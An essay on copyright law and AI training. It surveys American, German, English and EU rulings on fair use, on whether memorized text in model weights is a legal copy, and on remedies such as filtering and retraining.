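People can be liable under copyright law for reproducing what they have learned, as George Harrison was in *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976). Judge Richard Owen compared Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine" phrase by phrase. "He's So Fine" has one short musical phrase four times and then another phrase four times. Neither phrase was new, but Owen found the combination highly unusual. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length in place of the fourth repetition. Both songs also have a small ornamental note at the same point.

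Owen concluded that Harrison had subconsciously used a tune that had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember. This was still infringement because Harrison had known the earlier song, which topped the American chart in 1963, and his own was substantially the same.

Comparing AI training to human learning doesn't excuse a model that outputs protected text, because the law held George Harrison's side responsible for copying he never intended. The comparison may even make the developer's defense harder. Someone who accuses a songwriter has to show that he probably heard the earlier song, while a developer's training records can show whether a book was in the data.

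The case doesn't make learning itself an infringement, however. Harrison was liable for the song he wrote, and nobody suggested that he had wronged the Chiffons' songwriter by hearing, liking or remembering "He's So Fine". A court following this pattern would let developers train freely and hold someone responsible when a model reproduces a protected work.

Brauneis thinks the pattern leaves out the fact that human learners have no blanket immunity either, because a person who makes copies in order to learn can infringe copyright before producing anything. A developer that wants to be treated like a human learner would therefore still have to justify the copies in its dataset, as Anthropic did under fair use.

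Lemley and Casey want fair use to justify copying for training. Under their proposal for "fair learning", a court would consider the copier's purpose. If a system copies whole works only to extract facts, ideas and patterns, the copying should usually be fair. They see a harder case when the purpose is to reproduce the works' expression.

*Bartz* is hard to classify under that test. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for their expressive qualities, because customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the authors did. But "good writing" can mean protected sentences or unprotected technique, and he thought only technique had reached the public. To apply Lemley and Casey's test, a court would need a way to tell the two apart inside a training run, where the same weight updates teach both.

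A 2025 proposal would judge the fairness of training by whether the developer's choices increased memorization. Researchers can measure memorization, which makes this test more practical than one based on the developer's purpose. Cooper and colleagues, for instance, extracted far more of *The Alchemist* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B than from two other companies' models of similar size. A court could ask Meta what it did differently, for example whether it failed to remove duplicate copies of the book.

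The test would fit most naturally under the third factor, the amount taken. For that factor, Alsup asked whether the copying was "reasonably necessary" to the new use. He did not require strict necessity. By the same standard, a developer might have to show that the memorization its choices caused was reasonably necessary to build a good model.

That would often be hard to decide. If Feldman is right, a good learner has to memorize some rare cases, and Huang and colleagues found that models memorize more as they get better at predicting text. Some extra memorization may therefore come from a model being more capable, not from careless training. A judge would need a baseline, such as the same model trained on data without duplicates, and training a second large model to settle a lawsuit would be very expensive. The test also wouldn't cover the romance novelist who lost 4,000 sales to books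 that copied nothing.

### The cases in New York

The largest set of American cases is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers describe the same process as unlicensed copying that leads to competing products.

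All sides asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The authors want a ruling that the two companies infringed by pirating books, copying them for training and "trading the books between them as currency" (Authors Guild, 2026). The Copyright Alliance argued in a 29 October brief that neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* helps the defendants, and that a real market now exists for licensing works to AI developers.

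The US government sided with OpenAI on training. According to *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government wants courts to judge training separately from a model's outputs. Under that approach, training a language model on copyrighted text would not infringe unless a distinct use substituted for the protected expression. This position is close to the pattern of the Harrison case and much more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's report.

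Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November and had not ruled by the middle of that month. He can consider rulings by the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, and by Alsup and Chhabria, who sit in California, but those rulings don't bind him.

Memorization is at issue in the New York litigation, though it was not in *Bartz*. The *Times* attached to its 2023 complaint examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replies that this hardly ever happens in practice. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) says the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken.

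Twenty-four verbatim outputs in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million, or about 1,200 in a billion chats. That could be negligible or substantial, depending on what the outputs were. Because the rate includes chats about recipes, homework and everything else, it doesn't measure how often people who want to read a particular article for free manage to get it from the model, which is what matters for a newspaper's sales.

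### Which findings could change a result

None of the American rulings on training turned on a finding about how models learn. Alsup came closest, and he used the comparison with readers without examining it. What decided the cases was the purpose of the product, the source of the copies, or the evidence about the market:

| Ruling | Result | Main ground | Finding about memory that could matter |
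|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, training | Fair use | New purpose, and no infringing output alleged | Recited passages reach users despite the filters |
| *Bartz*, pirated library | Not fair use | Source of the books | None |
| *Kadrey* | Fair use | No good evidence of market harm | The model can reproduce much of the plaintiff's own book |
| *Ross* | Not fair use | Similar purpose, direct competitor | None apparent |
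| *Bright Tunes* | Infringement | Harrison knew the earlier song and his own was substantially the same | None, since unconscious copying counted |

The most useful evidence for an author would be about recitation under realistic conditions, including how much of the book a user has to supply. Cooper and colleagues' sliding-window method requires typing in half of *1984*, which nobody would do to avoid buying the book. Their near-complete copy of the first Harry Potter novel, prompted by only its opening words, is much closer to a free substitute. The long passages that researchers have recovered from commercial models bear on Alsup's assumption that filters work.

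Evidence of memorization would help only the authors whose books a model can recite. It would be harder to use in a class action on behalf of every author in a dataset, because each book would need its own test.

A court's decision probably doesn't depend on whether a model's weights resemble the neocortex, or whether attention works like recall in the hippocampus. Ross would still have lost if its program had been modelled faithfully on a lawyer's brain, and Anthropic would still have pirated books for its library however its models learned. A judge who was persuaded that models learn quite differently from people could still agree with Judge Alsup about the purpose of the use, since courts have allowed scanning books for a search engine, which is also very different from reading.

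When an author complains that a model recites her work, the developer wants to show that the model generalizes rather than memorizes. But generalization is the problem in a complaint about market dilution, because a model that generalizes well can write thousands of convincing new romances that crowd out the author's own. Removing every memorized passage from the weights would answer the complaint about recitation without weakening the one about dilution.

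## Whether a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it

The American rulings on training mostly concerned copies that developers made while building a model. Whether the finished weights are a copy of a book is a separate legal question. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorized nearly all of *1984*. If its weights contain a copy of the novel, Meta distributes that copy with every download, even if the training was lawful. Otherwise, the publisher has a claim only when the model reproduces the novel in its output.

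The law doesn't treat a person who has memorized a poem as a copy of it, though that person may infringe copyright by printing the poem or performing it for an audience. A hard drive that holds the poem is a copy even if nobody ever opens the file. A model's weights have something in common with both. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), models do not store text as a hard drive does, but they can reproduce exact training content when prompted.

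### Minds, disks and the legal definitions

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A work is fixed if it is stable enough to last for more than a moment. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

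Neither text mentions brains or neural networks. Read literally, the American definition might even cover a memorized poem, since a brain is a material object and the memory can last for decades. The law must leave people out for some reason other than the wording, and that reason can't be that human memory is imprecise, because many Muslims know the whole Quran word for word. A better explanation is that a court that treated someone's memory as an unlicensed copy could order her to destroy it, and nobody should have that power over another person's mind.

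The reason for exempting people would not extend to a model even if its weights stored a poem in exactly the same way as the neocortex does, because a company owns the weights, duplicates them and sells access to them, as it might with any other file. Whether a model is a copy therefore depends on whether a machine can recover the text from it, and perhaps on how easily.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

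On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court became the first European court to find that a language model contained a copy of a text. GEMA, a German society that collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI replied that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store text.

The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with what ChatGPT wrote. According to PwC's *LG München*, they ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the weights held the lyrics in full and that this was a reproduction under German and EU law. They also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

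A model's output shows that a text came from its weights if the words had no other possible source. A chatbot that searches the web can load a page of lyrics into its context window and copy them from there, in which case its answer is not evidence that the lyrics are in its weights. But if search is off and the prompt is short, a long, exact lyric could only have come from the weights.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for patterns, trends and similar information. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judges held that the exception covers training in principle but not memorization, because copying a whole lyric into a model goes beyond analysing it.

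The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left damages for later. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Not all German scholars oppose the ruling, and Förster (2026) cites some who agree that a memorized work in a model is a reproduction.

### Photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court had ruled the other way in a case about pictures. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

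The remaining claim was about importing the finished model. English law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", an article whose making infringed copyright or would have done so in the UK. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarizes Getty's theory that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its photographers' rights.

Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so software can be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored or reproduced any copyright work (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

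Much of the difference from the Munich ruling comes from what each claimant tried to prove. GEMA produced outputs that matched nine particular lyrics, while Getty's claim about the model did not depend on finding any of its photographs in the weights. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty now argues on appeal that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Smith's ruling covers models that store no works, so it leaves open how an English court should treat a model that recites a novel.

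A High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins on its own theory, memorization would hardly matter, because a model could be an infringing copy of every work it was trained on, including the vast majority that it can't reproduce.

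### Six melodies and 176 attempts

The Munich judges returned to the subject on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, which had compared its song generator to a human musician. This time the claim concerned the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", rather than the lyrics. Conventus Law has a detailed account of the ruling, which is not final.

GEMA's lawyers typed in a song's lyrics, its title and a style, and left the melody, harmony and rhythm to the model. They ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The judges reasoned that lyrics affect which notes fall on stressed syllables but not the shape of a tune, since a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. They concluded that if the model produced the original melody, it must have come from the weights.

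This is weaker evidence than a word-for-word lyric, because pop melodies are short and often resemble one another. Repetition also gives chance more opportunities. Suppose an unrelated tune had one chance in a thousand of sounding like the original to an ordinary listener. Over 176 attempts, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁷⁶ ≈ 16 percent

That is too high to rule out coincidence for one song. But the chance of all six songs matching by luck, even with 176 attempts each, would be about one in 56,000. Memorization is therefore a much better explanation, provided GEMA didn't test many other songs and leave them out. A stronger test would have used songs released after training ended, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels from 2025. If the model never produced the tunes of those songs from their lyrics, coincidence would no longer plausibly explain the six matches.

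Suno argued that its model could not hold even 1 percent of its training data. The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model held six songs, not all of its training data. The experiments on capacity support the judges. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and a tenth of 1 percent of just one million is 1,000 songs.

The judges compared the model to a JPEG, in which information about one part of the picture can be scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which leaves out sounds listeners wouldn't notice but is still a copy of the song. They also relaxed the standard from the OpenAI case, so a model no longer has to take over the whole work. The standard now depends on which part of the work the model has taken over, not how much.

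### How far the compression comparison works

Critics of the comparison with compressed music files can point to real differences. Someone who compresses a music collection gets back every song, but Llama could reproduce very few of the passages that Cooper and colleagues drew at random. The owner of an MP3 also knows what is in the file and can delete it, whereas a developer can't delete a passage from a model by finding where it is stored. Huang and colleagues found no single place in a model that held a whole memorized passage.

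They also found that a model rebuilds part of a passage from its general command of language. The passage can still count as stored, because ordinary compression works in a similar way. A program with a built-in English dictionary can shrink a novel by leaving out whatever the dictionary can supply, and the result is still a copy of the novel to anyone who has the program.

A model is not a compressed copy of its training data, but it can contain a compressed copy of one book. The book has no identifiable location in the model's weights, which makes it harder to remove but not harder to recover.

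Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, raises two further difficulties: the encoding is probabilistic, and nobody can perceive a work by looking at the weights. The second objection is weak, since nobody can hear a song by looking at an MP3 either. The probabilistic encoding is a more serious difficulty, because an MP3 plays the same song each time, while a model may need anywhere from a couple of attempts to thousands to reproduce a text.

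### A toothpick and a novel

When *The New York Times* showed that GPT-4 could write out its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the claim by comparing the model to a toothpick. If you measured a toothpick precisely enough, turned its length into binary digits and translated them into English, you could find any article in it, provided you knew where to look. By this reasoning, the text comes from the user's prompt, and the model is a neutral tool.

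Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, use the toothpick to explain what they think is wrong with this view. They hold that a model has memorized a text if someone could recover the text from it, whether or not anyone has tried. They treat extraction and regurgitation, in which the text comes out regardless of what the user intended, as only symptoms of something that happened during training. They argue that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it in the legal sense, but they take no position on whether such copies are lawful.

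The measure of memorization that Morris and colleagues used shows why the toothpick comparison fails. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, someone who has the model needs another −log₂ *p* bits to reconstruct the text. The instructions for reading an article from a toothpick must contain about as many bits as the article, so the toothpick contributes nothing. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, produced a nearly exact copy of a 304-page novel from the novel's first few words.

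The same formula separates how much of a text the weights contain from how hard it is to get out:

| Text | Chance of getting it in one attempt | Average attempts needed | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strongly memorized 50-token passage | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| A song that needed 176 identical prompts | About 0.6% | 176 | 7.5 |
| The weakest passage that Cooper and colleagues counted as extracted | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
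| A 50-token passage from a novel published after training | Below one in a quadrillion | Over a quadrillion | 50 or more |

The figure for the song is rough because it rests on a single match, which was to a melody and not an exact recording. But the gap between the last two rows is very large. When a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, it is missing only 10 bits of the passage. With general ability alone it would be missing at least 50, so nearly all of the passage is in the weights. Someone who wanted to read the passage would still find the model almost useless.

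### Presence or ease of retrieval

Those two rows also correspond to a legal disagreement. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition depends on whether the text is in the model. Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts will take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is easy to get out of the model. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, but he and Cooper call that result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law.

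Under their approach, the first Harry Potter novel would very probably count as a copy inside Llama 3.1 70B, and *Sandman Slim* would not. *The Alchemist* would be a hard case. Cooper and colleagues could extract about half of it by supplying the 50 tokens before each passage, but a user who has to supply that text already has most of the book.

The functional approach also makes the answer depend on how good extraction methods are. When Cooper and colleagues allowed small errors, they could recover a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that exact matching had missed. A model could therefore start to count as a copy when a better method appears, even though its weights have not changed. That is odd for a definition of a physical object, but it makes more sense as a rule about harm, because an author loses few sales to a model if ordinary users cannot get the book out of it.

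In the Suno case, the Munich court held that a reproduction in the weights doesn't have to be repeatable at will, and that one matching output per song was enough to prove it. The court did consider ease of retrieval when it rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because users who may need 176 attempts can't get a song when they choose. No American court has yet decided whether weights can be a copy. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup assumed they could but still found the training to be fair use, so in the United States a copy in the weights does not automatically make the developer liable.

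Other critics think courts should ignore what is inside the model. *Persistence of memorization*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, argues that courts should look at the output instead, because authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not over memorization. It also argues that memorization is rare and comes almost entirely from repetition in the training data. The post praises Smith's approach and expresses hope that the Munich ruling will prove an outlier.

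The evidence about repetition is good, but the rarity of memorization across all books does not rebut the claim of someone who owns a lyric that the model does recite. The blog and the Munich judges disagree less about proof than the tone suggests, since the judges also relied on outputs. They differ over whether an output also proves that an unlawful copy existed before anyone typed a prompt.

A better reason to keep the two ideas apart, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* proposes, is that they cover different material. Memorization, as researchers measure it, includes text that an author doesn't own. For example, the passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book that Phi 4 could continue were quotations from other people. Copyright also covers more than near-exact text, and a court held George Harrison liable for infringement after comparing two melodies. Evidence of memorization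 can prove that a passage is in the weights, but a judge must still decide whether the claimant owns the passage and whether an exception applies.

### The advice to the EU's highest court

Many disputes in Europe depend on how the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the 2001 directive and the exception for text and data mining. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian operator of news sites complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. An advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

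*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional. He thought the exception for text and data mining generally lets developers train on protected works without permission.

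The Advocate General discussed the finished model separately from the steps of training, in a part called "The trained model in itself". That part falls under a heading that describes the use of works for training as involving acts of reproduction. The heading also covers the copies in a dataset, so it doesn't show that he sides with Munich. The Court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), covers the data-mining exception but not whether a trained model is a copy. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. If they follow his advice on the training questions, they won't settle the dispute over weights in this case.

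Szpunar's main advice concerns chatbots that retrieve news articles from the web. He thinks this can infringe if the chatbot gets around a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot that only reports the facts does not infringe in that way. The article enters the context window as ordinary text, so lawyers don't have to argue about what the weights contain. This makes the context window, which some versions of the brain comparison liken to the fast-learning hippocampus, an easier legal case than the weights.

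### What a court can order

A court can forbid a songwriter to publish a song that copies another and can make him pay, but it can't order him to forget the tune. A developer whose model has memorized a song has more options. Some remove the song from the model, while others only keep it from reaching users.

Filtering is the cheapest option, and it helped Anthropic's case before Judge Alsup. If courts look only at outputs, a good filter may be all the law requires. But the filter has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones, as the *Great Gatsby* passage showed.

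If the weights themselves are an unlawful copy, a filter that stops users from retrieving the text doesn't end the infringement. The Munich judges treated the reproduction in Suno's weights and the offer of the model to the public as separate infringements. They reasoned that the offer infringed because users could retrieve the songs, even if nobody did. An effective filter might therefore resolve the complaint about the offer, but the reproduction on the company's German servers would remain.

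A developer could then try to remove the song from the weights, but current methods are imperfect. Passages that Huang and colleagues had suppressed often came back when the prompt was reworded, and Merullo and colleagues' weight edit damaged the model's other abilities. Neither method gives a judge a simple way to check that a company has obeyed. The missing-bits measure could help, since an expert could compare the model's probability for the song with its probabilities for similar songs it had never trained on. If they were alike, little or nothing specific to that song would be left.

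Retraining without the song is the most reliable remedy but by far the most expensive, and it would be hard to justify for a large model over nine lyrics or six tunes. Removing duplicates before training is cheaper, and a developer could do it for the next version while filtering the current version's output.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which criticizes the first Munich ruling, would require developers only to take reasonable care by removing duplicates, filtering, making the model unlearn memorized works and responding to complaints. Users who deliberately coaxed out a protected text would bear most of the responsibility. This rule suits a case in which a user types half a novel to get the other half, but not the Harry Potter example, where the user supplies a few opening words and so contributes almost none of the text. The model is also not a neutral tool like a video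 recorder, which copies whatever its owner chooses. Llama can recite *1984* but not *Sandman Slim* because of how Meta trained it.

The Munich judges put the whole risk of memorization on the developer and said that if current technology can't prevent it, the data-mining exception does not cover training on protected works. Taken literally, this could forbid most unlicensed training in the EU, because no one can prove that a model trained on billions of pages has memorized none of them. It is also hard to reconcile with the judges' own view that the exception covers training in principle. A standard based on measured risk would be more workable, since developers can test how much of its training text a model reproduces and reduce that amount.

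Filters and retraining work only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic can change what Claude's users see within a day. Once people have downloaded Llama's weights, Meta can't filter their copies or replace them with a retrained version. A court could order Meta to stop offering the model, but the order wouldn't remove the files already on other people's computers. The legal status of the weights therefore matters most for open models, where a publisher can't rely on anyone to stop users from extracting a memorized novel.
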